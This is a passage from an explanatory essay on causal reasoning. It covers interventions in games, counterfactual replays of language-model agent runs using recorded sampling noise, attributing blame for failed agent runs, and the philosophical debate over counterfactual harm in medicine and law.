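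*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these two kinds of change. A *post-policy* intervention changes an action after all the agents have settled on their policies. The agents know about a *pre-policy* intervention before they choose their policies, so they can adapt to it. To represent both, Hammond and colleagues add a variable for each agent's policy to the causal graph, with arrows between these variables to show which policies depend on which others.

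Their main example is a job market. A worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and decides whether to go to university, which lowers a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. Getting a job raises the worker's payoff by 5. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. The only input to its automated hiring system is whether the applicant has a degree.

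Hammond and colleagues assume that the worker and the firm reach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could do better by changing only its own policy. In some equilibria, every worker goes to university and the firm hires all graduates. In others, nobody goes and the firm hires everyone without a degree. In that case, the firm's policy towards graduates is arbitrary, because it never meets any.

Suppose someone forces the worker to go to university, at an average cost of 1.5. If the policies are already fixed, the worker's expected payoff depends on the equilibrium. It is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 if the firm hires graduates, but −1.5 if the firm's arbitrary policy is to reject them. If the firm learns of the requirement before setting its policy, it knows that a degree no longer reveals anything about the worker. Its expected payoff is then 0.5 from hiring everyone and −0.5 from rejecting everyone,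 so it hires everyone, and the worker's expected payoff is 3.5 regardless of the original equilibrium. In a variant that Hammond and colleagues calculate, a lottery sends half of all workers to university. The firm again hires everyone, and the worker's expected payoff is 4.25.

A counterfactual query also uses evidence about the worker. In another equilibrium, lazy workers never go to university, hard workers go half the time and the firm hires every graduate. A worker without a degree is then lazy with probability 2/3. If this worker had gone to university, their expected payoff would have been 5 − (2/3 · 2 + 1/3 · 1), or about 3.33. For a worker picked at random, it would have been 3.5.

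For such queries, Hammond and colleagues define a *structural causal game*, a structural causal model whose equations for the agents' decisions stay unspecified until the agents choose their policies. A policy that involves chance raises the same problem as a transition table. Hammond and colleagues assume that an agent randomises independently in each situation, so its action in one situation gives no information about how its random choice would have turned out in another.

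Noise monotonicity has a different implication for the clinician. Suppose the clinician accepts 60% of recommendations in every state and accepted the one at step 11. If a single draw governs the decision and "accept" comes first in the order, the clinician would also have accepted at step 11 after an override at step 10. If there is instead a separate draw for each state, and the override would have changed the patient's state by step 11, the chance of accepting is only 60%. The 0.374 for later decisions therefore depends on assumptions about the agents' equations as well as the patient's.

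*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the framework to interventions that only some agents see before choosing their policies. For example, a hospital could announce a new override rule to its clinicians while the AI continues with the policy it learned under the old one.

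## A language-model agent's run replayed with one action changed

No data could test the equations behind the sepsis patient's 82%. An evaluator studying a language-model agent is in a better position, because some of the randomness comes from software they can inspect and record. The agent generates text, and other programs carry out some of it as actions, such as searching a database or sending an email. When a run fails, the evaluator can restore the situation just before one action, change the action and let the agent continue. People call this a replay, but they use the word for two procedures that answer different questions.

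### Fresh draws or the original draws

Suppose the successor is a customer-service agent that has replaced an older one, and the shop owes a customer a full refund. The agent opens either the outdated or the current policy document, then writes "full" or "half" on the refund form. It writes "full" 40% of the time after reading the outdated document and 70% after reading the current one. On the logged run, it opened the outdated document and wrote "half", so the run failed.

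**Fresh draws.** The evaluator swaps in the current document and lets the agent choose its next words at random again. Over many repetitions, 70% of the runs succeed. This answers an interventional query, because all the evidence comes from before the changed action:

P(success | do(current document), log up to that point)

**Original draws.** The agent reads the current document but gets the same random numbers as on the logged run. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* calls this requirement the "same-world constraint". Because the draws are the same, the logged failure is evidence about them. Six in ten sets of draws lead to "half" after the outdated document. If the current document never turns a "full" into a "half", three of those six lead to "full" after the current document, so the counterfactual probability of "full" is 0.5.

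The two procedures' results differ even more when the change doesn't affect the outcome. Suppose the evaluator edits only the agent's greeting to the customer, which doesn't affect the refund.

| Change | Success with fresh draws | Success with original draws |
|---|---|---|
| Different greeting | 0.4 | 0 |
| Current document | 0.7 | 0.5 |

An evaluator who used fresh draws might conclude that a better greeting would have made the failed run succeed four times in ten, when in fact it never would have.

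### Turning the sampler into equations

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it assigns a probability to every possible choice, based on the prompt and the text so far. A separate piece of software, the sampler, then picks one at random according to these probabilities. The probabilities do not determine which token the sampler would have picked had they been different, so they are not enough to answer a counterfactual query.

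*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) independently filled this gap with the Gumbel-max model from the sepsis case. At every position, the model adds a separate noise term to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total.

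The winning token is added to the text, and the text so far determines the probabilities at the next position. The prompt and the noise terms therefore determine the whole text, so the model and its sampler form a structural causal model. The evaluator can replace one token, or a whole action, and solve the equations from that point on.

In the refund example, the agent writes "half" if the noise for "half" minus the noise for "full" is above a threshold. The threshold is log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41 after the outdated document and log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 after the current one.

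| Noise for "half" minus noise for "full" | Probability | After the outdated document | After the current document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −0.41 | 0.4 | full | full |
| Between −0.41 and 0.85 | 0.3 | half | full |
| Above 0.85 | 0.3 | half | half |

If the software recorded a difference of 0.2, the agent would certainly have written "full" after reading the current document. If it recorded 1.0, the agent would still have written "half". Without a recording, the evaluator knows only that the difference was above −0.41, so the probability of "full" is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

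Recording the noise takes little memory. Chatzi and colleagues save the random number generator's state at each token and regenerate the noise from it when needed, instead of storing a value for every token in the vocabulary. Restarting with the same random seed would misalign the noise, because the edited text is now part of the input and the first random numbers would be used for the tokens that follow it.

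Ravfogel and colleagues developed hindsight Gumbel sampling for text whose noise nobody recorded. At each position, the method draws a plausible total of score plus noise for the token that was chosen, then a lower total for every other token. Subtracting the model's scores from these totals gives noise that would have produced the observed text. Each repetition gives different noise and possibly a different counterfactual text, so the result is a distribution over counterfactual texts.

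A recording gives the exact counterfactual text only if the software picks tokens with the Gumbel sampler. Another sampler could have the same token probabilities but produce different counterfactual text. Ravfogel and colleagues concede this and justify the Gumbel model by its long use in research on how people choose. An evaluator who runs the successor's software can install the Gumbel sampler before the run starts, so they don't need that justification.

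### What the counterfactual texts show

Chatzi and colleagues installed such a sampler in two open models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. In one test, Llama wrote a story about a Captain Lyra who finds a legendary island and ends up alone. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and generated the rest again. With fresh random draws, the new story diverged from the original after a few words. When they reused the original draws, the next part stayed the same, but Maeve then wished for her lost love and got him back. Because the draws were the same, the new name must have caused the different ending.

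They also replaced single tokens in answers to 2,000 questions, twice per answer. On average, the text after the change was closer to the original when it was generated with the original random draws than with fresh ones.

In another experiment, the models wrote fictional census records. The men and women in Llama's records had exactly the same median income. Chatzi and colleagues changed each person's sex and regenerated the later entries with the original noise. Most of the men would have had the same or a lower income if they had been women, and most of the women would have had the same or a higher income if they had been men. Regenerating the entries with new noise could also have shown an average effect, but not what would have changed for a particular person.

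Ravfogel and colleagues changed the model instead of the text. For a successor, this is like asking what a differently built agent would have written with the same random draws. One of their edits altered GPT2-XL's stored knowledge so that the Louvre was in Rome. They then generated counterfactual versions of 75 sentences in which the original model had placed the museum in Paris. Of these, 54.6% mentioned Rome and 45.4% still mentioned Paris, and other details often changed too. Even continuations of unrelated Wikipedia sentences changed by 10–15%, and other ways of modifying models changed them more. With fresh random draws, these side effects would have been hard to see, because the text would have changed even without an edit.

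Holding the noise fixed for each token can preserve an agent's choice of token while changing what the action means. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a text game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. If the bear is replaced with a lion, the token-level method makes "2" more likely again, even though option 2 is now to face the animal. Pona and colleagues instead label each action by its meaning, such as cautious or brave, infer the noise behind the label and then choose an action that fits. In their tests on games, short biographies and Reddit comments, this kept the meaning more consistent than the token-level method did.

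This method is useful for describing an agent's character, but it deliberately replaces the sampler's own equations, so it doesn't give the action that the software would have produced. If the successor ran on recorded Gumbel noise, it would have picked option 2 whenever the sampler's equations give that result, however out of character that seems.

Later papers use the recorded noise in other ways. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) replays it on a changed input to produce alternative versions of students' writing, with a setting that controls how closely the new text follows the old. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) applies the comparison of twin worlds to reinforcement learning for agents.

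### Randomness outside the agent

An agent's run also depends on tools, users and other agents. As in the sepsis model, the world has its own noise, and the Gumbel recording includes only the agent's noise. A log contains the replies to the agent's requests, but not the replies that other requests would have received.

In the refund example, suppose the payment service rejects one request in ten, and it accepted the half refund. If rejections come from outages, the service was working at that moment and would have accepted the full refund too. If the service accepts or rejects each amount independently, it would have accepted the full refund with probability 0.9. The log is consistent with both mechanisms, as the casino's records were with both dealers. How a human customer would have replied is even harder to determine, because nobody can record the noise behind a person's reply.

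*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of this problem. Their system replays the recorded responses up to a chosen point and then lets the agents continue live. In one case, Wikipedia's server answered a request in the original run but refused it in the replay because it had received too many requests.

The language model's outputs may also vary in ways that the sampler's noise does not capture. Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay* that models hosted by a provider can give different outputs even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove random choice, because rounding errors depend on which other requests the provider processes at the same time. A model running alone on a local machine with a fixed seed replayed exactly.

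Simulators give the evaluator more control. *CounterPlay* (2026) restores a driving simulator to an earlier moment, changes one car's driving style and gives each driver the same random draws in every version. The other drivers still react to what happens. Because these draws are new rather than taken from the recorded drive, the comparison removes differences in luck between versions but doesn't show how the recorded drive would have ended.

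Small departures from exact replay may be tolerable if they are random. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) uses replays to train software-engineering agents. When some replayed outputs came from other reruns, performance fell only gradually, and averaging two replays recovered about half a percentage point. Averaging cannot correct for systematic changes in the environment since the original run, such as a website's new layout.

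### Replays with no random draws

If nothing in the replay is random, using fresh random draws gives the same answer as reusing the original ones. Rovai (2026) builds deterministic world models in *Deterministic Event-Graph Substrates as World Models for Counterfactual Reasoning*. Each model stores a world as a log of facts. To answer a counterfactual query, it copies the log up to a chosen moment, changes a fact and applies the same fixed rules from there.

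For some questions, Rovai uses a shortcut instead of a replay. To determine whether a collision would have happened without a certain object, the program traces the collision back through all earlier contacts between the objects involved. If the removed object appears anywhere in that history, its answer is that the collision would not have happened.

The shortcut works only if the log contains every relevant event, and it fails if removing the object causes a collision between two others that didn't collide in the log. It also treats every earlier contact as necessary for a later collision, although a ball that was only grazed might have had the same collision anyway. On CLEVRER, a benchmark about colliding objects, Rovai's program correctly answered 99.86% of the questions about what caused an observed collision. With an extra rule for new collisions, it correctly answered 59.85% of the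 counterfactual questions, compared with 75.6% for a neural network. Rovai's program scored 100% on his own benchmark about a simulated village, but the program's replay defines the correct answers in that benchmark.

*Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* uses counterfactual language for an interventional question. It studies "false memory", in which an agent applies stored experience where it no longer holds, such as driving habits from the United States in Britain. The question is how the agent's internal state would have changed had it faced a different query with the same memory. One of the paper's propositions shows that giving the agent that memory and the new query yields the same answer. The memory came before the query, and the method reads the internal state before the model writes anything, so there is no sampling noise to preserve.

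The direction the state moves indicates whether the memory is false. In the paper's tests, the score ranked a false memory above a sound one 76–97% of the time, depending on the type of false memory. This is evidence about how the agent tends to respond, not about how a particular failed run would have ended.

### Blaming one step for a failure

A developer with a failed run often wants to know which step to blame. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a *decisive error* as a mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. If there are several, they blame the earliest. Their definition also assumes that the agents act correctly at every later step. Neither kind of replay guarantees this, since a real agent might make a new mistake after the correction. Taken literally, the definition would make a harmless first mistake decisive,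 because correcting it and everything after it should lead to success.

Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark, Who&When, without replaying any runs. Three experts read failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and agreed on the agent and step to blame. The experts were initially unsure about 15–30% of their labels. The best automated methods at the time matched the labelled agent in 53.5% of cases and the labelled step in 14.2%.

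Newer methods do better. *FALAT* (2026) matched the labelled step in 46.0% of runs by automatically generated teams of agents and 29.1% of runs by a hand-built team. For the hand-built team, allowing an error of up to five steps raised the figure to 53.4%. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduced TraceElephant, a benchmark that provides full execution traces but still scores answers against labels. *ReCast* (2026) reports that recent models that checked the log one step at a time found the labelled step in 11–32% of cases across Who&When and TraceElephant.

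Replaying the run tests a diagnosis more directly than a label does. Shah's method redraws one step and everything after it, then measures how often the run still fails. Shah calls this counterfactual attribution, but the method uses new random draws, so the question is interventional. As with the greeting, an irrelevant early step can seem important because the method also redraws the decisive later step. Shah therefore attributes the failure to the latest step at which a redraw still changes the result. In the refund example, this would be the word "half", even though opening the right document is the more useful correction. Shah notes that using the same random numbers in both versions would isolate a step's own effect, but leaves this for later work because the texts soon diverge.

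Luan and colleagues also draw new samples after the changed step. They studied 536 failed runs from three multi-agent systems. Rerunning them from the beginning without any correction reproduced the original failure only 68% of the time, compared with 81% when they first restored the recorded steps before the error. Chance also changed the outcome of successful runs, with 85 of 162 reruns failing.

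Up to three complete reruns repaired 6.9% of the failures. One repair came from an agent that couldn't find the weather data it needed and guessed the right answer. A single correction repaired 20.2% when made at a suspicious step and 3.7% when made at a random step. Most of the improvement must come from the choice of step and the advice given there, though the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

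Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, correct for luck more carefully. Their agents do office work for a simulated online shop, where the tools and records are deterministic and only the agent's own choices are random. A second model reads a failed run and replaces one action, and the agent then continues five times with fresh draws. For comparison, the agent also continues five times from the same point with its original action. The score, called *causal repair*, is the difference between the two success rates:

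causal repair = success with the new action − success with the original action

The comparison with the original action matters because even replaying that action from a random step succeeded 27.7% of the time. In one case, a model changed a refund amount and all five continuations failed, although three of five had succeeded with the original action.

Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair of 13 models on 62 failures, at 51.3 percentage points, but none of the differences between models was statistically reliable. Canale and Soulis also ranked the models by how often they chose the same step as most of the others, as a substitute for human labels. GPT-6 Astra came first on that measure but eighth on causal repair, so agreement about where a run went wrong is a poor guide to which correction will work.

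Causal repair is interventional, even though the model that proposes the correction has seen the failure. In the refund example, the new document raises the success rate from 0.4 to 0.7, so causal repair would be 0.3, the average effect over all runs from that point. The new document would rescue at least half (0.3 / 0.6) of the runs that would otherwise fail, and without further assumptions it could rescue all of them.

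Canale and Soulis, however, keep only failures that almost always recur, so the two questions have closer answers. After Grok's corrections the agent succeeded 55.8% of the time, compared with about 4.5% with the original actions. If a single run had these rates, correcting the action and keeping the original draws would have turned between 54% and 58% of the failures from that point into successes. Fresh draws are therefore nearly as informative as the original ones when the original action almost always leads to failure.

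Canale and Soulis also tested models as live supervisors, which could replace one action during a run without knowing how the run would end. On the same 62 failures, GPT-6.1 Sol's causal repair fell from 45.2 points after the fact to 30.6 points live. It tended to intervene early by making the agent read a document, but the agent could still make its original mistake afterward. The other three models tested both ways showed no clear difference.

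## Two treatments with the same survival rate: does judging an action need counterfactuals?

A replay with fresh draws shows which correction would work best on average, and an evaluator often needs nothing more. Researchers disagree about whether judging an action ever requires a counterfactual answer. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) argue in *Counterfactual harm* that it does, because two actions can have the same average results even though only one of them harms people who would otherwise have been fine. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn reply that a choice not yet made depends only on the outcomes expected under each option.

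### Equal survival, unequal harm

*Counterfactual harm* opens with the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Survival is 80% either way, but according to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically prefer treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

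An appendix to *Counterfactual harm* gives equations for the example, in which three independent traits determine who survives.

| Trait | Share of patients | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 50% | The patient survives without treatment |
| Resistant | 40% | Treatment 1 does nothing |
| Allergic | 20% | Treatment 2 kills the patient |

With treatment 1, patients who are resistant and not robust die, which is 0.4 · 0.5 = 20% of patients. With treatment 2, the allergic 20% die, and half of them are robust.

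Richens and colleagues measure harm against a *default action* ā, such as giving no treatment. Let U be the person's utility, a the actual action, y the actual outcome and y* an outcome that the default could have produced. The harm is:

h(a, y) = Σ_y* P(Y_ā = y* | a, y) · max(0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y))

This is the expected amount by which the person would have been better off under the default. Cases where the default would have left them worse off count as zero, and a corresponding formula for benefit counts those cases instead. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm of a treatment is the probability that a patient dies with it but would have lived without it.

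| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80% | 80% |
| Would have died untreated, but live | 30% | 40% |
| Would have lived untreated, but die | 0% | 10% |

Benefit minus harm always equals the action's expected utility minus the default's. That difference is 30 points for both treatments, so someone who counts only survivors is indifferent between them.

An interventional comparison of average survival can't distinguish the treatments, because 80% of patients survive with either one and 50% survive with neither. Given only these rates, each treatment's harm could be anywhere from 0 to 20%. The allergy might affect only patients who would have died anyway, or only robust ones, and 80% of patients would still survive with treatment 2. The 10% figure depends on assuming that allergy and robustness are independent.

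A trial that recorded causes of death would distinguish the treatments, since only treatment 2 causes fatal allergic reactions. This comparison is also interventional, but its outcome is cause of death rather than survival. It would show that treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, but not that half of those patients would have lived without it.

### Objectives that ignore counterfactuals

Under the equations above, a designer can make an agent avoid treatment 2 by giving deaths after that treatment a lower score. But suppose the equations change so that treatment 1 kills some robust patients and treatment 2 kills none, while both survival rates stay at 80%. The scores stay the same, so the agent keeps choosing treatment 1, even though it is now the harmful one.

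Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call an objective *factual* if its score depends only on the context, the action and what actually happened, as most rewards in machine learning do. An action is *strictly harmful* if another action has at least as much expected utility and causes less expected harm. The theorem has these conditions:

- No unobserved factor influences both the action and the outcome.
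- In some context, the agent can choose the default action or at least two others.
- Outcomes matter enough that, for any two of these actions, the best result of one is better than the worst result of the other.

For every factual objective, some change in how outcomes arise then makes a policy that maximises the objective strictly harmful, even if the agent is retrained after the change. If the objective is the person's own utility, this can happen with just one action besides the default.

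Their remedy is to subtract a penalty for harm, with a weight λ above zero:

V = U − λh

An agent that maximises the expected value of V never takes a strictly harmful action, but it has to know the structural equations to calculate that value. The theorem shows that a factual objective cannot guarantee harmless behaviour. Its proof uses environments with identical outcome probabilities but different amounts of harm, so an agent trying to avoid harm could not learn from trials which environment it was in. Without the equations, an agent could still use an upper bound on harm, but that bound is 20% for both treatments, so it would not help the agent choose between them.

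Harm aversion also differs from risk aversion. In another of the paper's examples, Alice has an investment with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100, and her AI assistant finds a trade that would add $10 for certain. An assistant that penalises variance never makes this trade, however large the penalty. It resizes or cancels the investment instead, because it treats market swings as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, never reduces Alice's expected return, but it multiplies her stake by 20 if its harm aversion is low.

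Richens and colleagues also apply their measure to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to trial data. They find a dose that causes 90% less expected harm than the most effective dose, with only 2% less improvement in symptoms. This calculation assumes that the same random factors would have affected the patient at every dose, which the trial results do not establish.

### Different risks behind the same average

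Mueller and Pearl use an invented drug trial to argue that patients should care about more than average effects. The drug's average benefit is the same for both sexes, but it kills 21% of men and saves 49%, while it kills no women. They conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation, but that a man faces a difficult decision.

Mueller and Pearl give a simpler example in which a drug relieves pain, but 10% of patients die with or without it. The drug might have no effect on who dies, or it might save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. They expect everyone to welcome the drug if it has no effect on who dies. If it saves some patients and kills others, they expect it to frighten patients with mild pain and give hope to those whose suffering is unbearable.

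In both cases, a patient who doesn't know which group they belong to has a 10% chance of dying whether or not they take the drug. If they care only about survival and pain, they should take it in both. To justify a different choice, they would have to care about how they might die, or about whether their own decision was to blame.

### Deciding from predicted outcomes alone

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, would choose whichever option gives the better chance of recovery, given everything known about the patient. In Mueller and Pearl's example, 49% of men survive if doctors give them all the drug, compared with 21% if none get it. Suppose a doctor takes "first, do no harm" to mean that harm should count three times as much as benefit. The benefit, 0.49, is less than three times the harm, 0.21, so the doctor withholds the drug, and 28 more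 men in every hundred die. Any rule that uses the same information but chooses the option with worse survival leads to more deaths, which Dawid and Senn find hard to call ethical.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, draw the same implication for policy, that in general more people will die. They describe an alternative *interventionist* definition, under which a doctor harms a patient by choosing a treatment with worse expected results, given what is known about that patient. Neither treatment 1 nor treatment 2 harms anyone in this sense compared with no treatment, because both raise the chance of survival from 50% to 80%.

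Dawid's *Causal Inference Without Counterfactuals* (2000) sets out the philosophical objection that underlies the practical one. As Dawid and Senn restate it, supposing that a patient's outcomes with and without the drug both exist before treatment makes sense only if the present state of the universe and the laws of physics completely determine the future. Even then, nobody has the information needed to predict these outcomes, so our decisions must rest on probabilities. Inference should therefore not depend on how the two outcomes pair up, which no evidence can settle. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he calls Pearl's use of counterfactuals to choose treatments "utterly meaningless".

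Sarvet and Stensrud also raise a concern about accountability. If a health service aims to avoid counterfactual harm, patients will almost never find out whether it harmed them, and nobody can use results to compare its policy with another. They present arguments for this side but endorse neither approach.

Dawid and Senn also doubt that researchers can combine trials with ordinary records as Mueller and Pearl do, because the method requires both to describe similar people. They cite TARGET, a study of arthritis drugs in which some centres compared lumiracoxib with naproxen and others compared it with ibuprofen. The protocols were nearly identical, yet patients on lumiracoxib had different outcomes in the two groups of centres. A trial and ordinary records are likely to differ more.

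Even where the combined data are sound, Dawid and Senn see a better use for them. In the example, no man survives if he is denied the drug when he would choose it or given it when he would avoid it. A doctor who asks each man what he would choose, and follows his answer, saves 70%. Mueller and Pearl get the same 70% by imagining a marker that identifies the men the drug would kill. The men's own inclination is such a marker, and a question that conditions on it is interventional, as in the example of the gamblers and their slot machines.

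### How far the replies succeed

Claims about paired outcomes do have some testable consequences. Suppose a survey in Mueller and Pearl's simpler case finds that everyone who was free to choose survived. The drug must then affect some people, because otherwise 10% would have died whatever they chose. If instead everyone who chose the drug died and everyone who avoided it survived, the drug cannot save anybody. Such data rule out some ways of pairing the outcomes but not others, so they justify bounds. Dawid's objection still applies to any single figure within the bounds that rests on an untestable assumption.

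The bounds can also help someone who accepts Dawid's approach. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that records of free choices raise the lower bound on harm exactly when the treatment helps patients who would choose it and hurts those who would avoid it, or the reverse. A doctor can then improve survival by asking about a patient's inclination. So an evaluator with no interest in counterfactual harm for its own sake can still learn from a raised lower bound that some patients should be treated differently.

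Another reply is that people sometimes know the mechanism. Dawid and Senn accept that in a deterministic and completely understood system, both outcomes are predictable before the choice, and the doctor should treat those who will benefit. They consider such cases very unusual in medicine. The half-adder and a language model with recorded sampling noise come much closer to such a system. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) proposes a compromise that keeps counterfactual probabilities without assuming that the world is deterministic.

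Part of the dispute is about values. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, compare two games with a 1/6 and a 1/7 chance of death. Suppose a life saved by choosing the safer game counts half as much as one saved by choosing the riskier game. If the outcomes of the two games are independent, the probability that a player would survive the safer game but not the riskier one is 6/42, and the probability of the reverse is 5/42. Halving the first figure gives 3/42, which is less than 5/42, so the riskier game is preferable under this rule, which is absurd.

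Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that a choice with these same numbers can be reasonable in another setting. A judge can release a defendant or set cash bail, and the defendant avoids rearrest with probability 5/6 if released and 6/7 with bail. Bail would prevent a rearrest for 14% of defendants and cause one for 12%. A judge who is especially reluctant to cause harm by coercion might sensibly choose release.

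Koch and colleagues prove that such preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the usual test of consistent choice under uncertainty, if the person ranks complete sets of potential outcomes, but can violate them if the person ranks only what actually happens. This answers the charge of incoherence. The complaint about evidence remains, because data can identify the expected value of a counterfactual utility only if the utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each potential outcome. Harm depends on a combination of outcomes, death with the treatment and survival without it, so a penalty for harm generally cannot be written as such a sum.

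When two treatments save equally many people, an agent can choose the less harmful one without losing any lives. Avoiding harm can conflict with saving lives when the survival rates differ. Suppose the allergy becomes rarer, so that treatment 2 saves 84% of patients and its expected harm is 8%. An agent with a harm penalty λ above 0.5 would still choose treatment 1, and four more patients in every hundred would die. Anyone who defends that choice has to explain why a death from the drug is so much worse than a death from the disease.

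Dawid and Senn's argument about decisions does not settle questions of blame and compensation, which concern a loss that has already happened. A court cannot use better predictions for future patients to determine whether the defendant's act made a difference to the patient in the case. Some courts may avoid needing a counterfactual answer by requiring near certainty. On one reading of American malpractice law that Sarvet and Stensrud discuss, a doctor is liable only if the patient was certain to do badly with the chosen treatment and well without it. The interventional probabilities would then be enough to predict both outcomes. A court that asks only whether the act *probably* made the difference does need a counterfactual answer, or bounds on one.

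### Harmful compared with what?

Even someone who knows the equations has to choose a default action to compare against. If the default is no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody and treatment 2 harms 10% of patients. If a guideline requires treatment 1 and the doctor gives nothing, the natural default is treatment 1, and the doctor's omission harms 30% of patients. A bystander has no such duty, so if the default is inaction, a bystander who gives no treatment has failed to help but caused no harm.

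Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object to measuring harm against a default action. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction to the drug. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor's action is compared with itself and the harm is zero, although the doctor clearly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a baseline and need not be the right thing to do. Asking whether the drug harmed the patient implies a baseline of no drug.

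Beckers and colleagues use a default *utility* instead. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome below this default and some alternative could have caused a better one. Their definition of causation lets the evaluator hold certain other events as they actually were. This matters when a second cause would have produced the same outcome without the first. In one of their examples, a man dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball would have killed him. He would have died even without the heart attack. But if the evaluator holds fixed that the cannonball did not kill him, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack counts as the cause of his death.

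*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) applies this approach to the two treatments and considers all the available actions together. The results differ from those of both simple defaults.

| Basis of comparison | Patients harmed by treatment 1 | Patients harmed by treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0% | 10% |
| The other treatment | 16% | 16% |
| Beckers and colleagues | 16% | 20% |

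The 16% arises because a fifth of the patients given either treatment die, and the other treatment would have saved four-fifths of those who die. The additional 4% in the last row matches the share of patients whom treatment 2 kills but who would have died whatever the doctor did.

Richens and colleagues object that doctors do not normally call a drug harmful just because another would have worked better. They also think the definition assigns blame to too many people. In their counterexample, an officer fails to rescue a drowning soldier, and a sharpshooter kills the soldier. A second sharpshooter would have killed him if the officer had attempted a rescue. If we hold fixed that the second sharpshooter did not fire, the officer's inaction counts as a harm, even though no rescue could have succeeded.

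Neither approach determines the baseline. Beckers and colleagues imagine an automated system that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do overall, but misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares the death with what would have happened if a doctor had made the diagnosis, while the hospital compares it only with outcomes that could occur under the best overall policy. Knowing every equation would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about what the patient was entitled to expect.

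### Whether to keep a successor, and whether it caused a loss

Suppose an evaluator has to decide whether to keep the prescribing program from the hospital example. Under the program 44.2% of patients survive, compared with 40% if the hospital withholds the drug from everyone and 47.1% under a program that always follows the rule about the symptom. Under Dawid and Senn's approach, the evaluator needs only these figures and would choose the program that always follows the rule.

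An evaluator averse to harm must also estimate how many patients the program kills. If withholding the drug is the default, the evaluator can calculate from the survival table for the two symptom groups that, among 10,000 patients, the program saves between 641 and 654 and kills between 221 and 234. This is a net gain of 420 lives, or 4.2 percentage points of survival. The program is therefore better than withholding the drug from everyone unless the harm penalty λ is above about 1.8 or 1.9, and most evaluators could make that choice without knowing the exact number of deaths. The rule-following program is better still on both survival and harm. It would kill nobody, because patients with the symptom always survive on the drug.

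Suppose a family asks whether the program caused a patient's death. The patient did not have the symptom, received the drug against the rule and died. The decision was bad, since the drug lowers the chance of survival for such patients from about 31% to 2%. But most of them would have died without the drug. Of the 750 patients in this position, the drug killed between 221 and 234, so the probability that it killed this patient is between 29% and 31%.

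If a court requires proof that the program more likely than not caused each death, all 750 families lose, although the program certainly killed more than 220 of the patients. If the hospital instead paid each family about 30% of the value of its loss, the total would be about right, but most of the money would go to families whose relative would have died anyway.

Whether the program harmed a patient without the symptom who died untreated depends on the baseline. The program followed its rule, so it caused no harm compared with what it was supposed to do. Compared with giving the drug, there is at most a 2.4% chance that withholding it caused the death.
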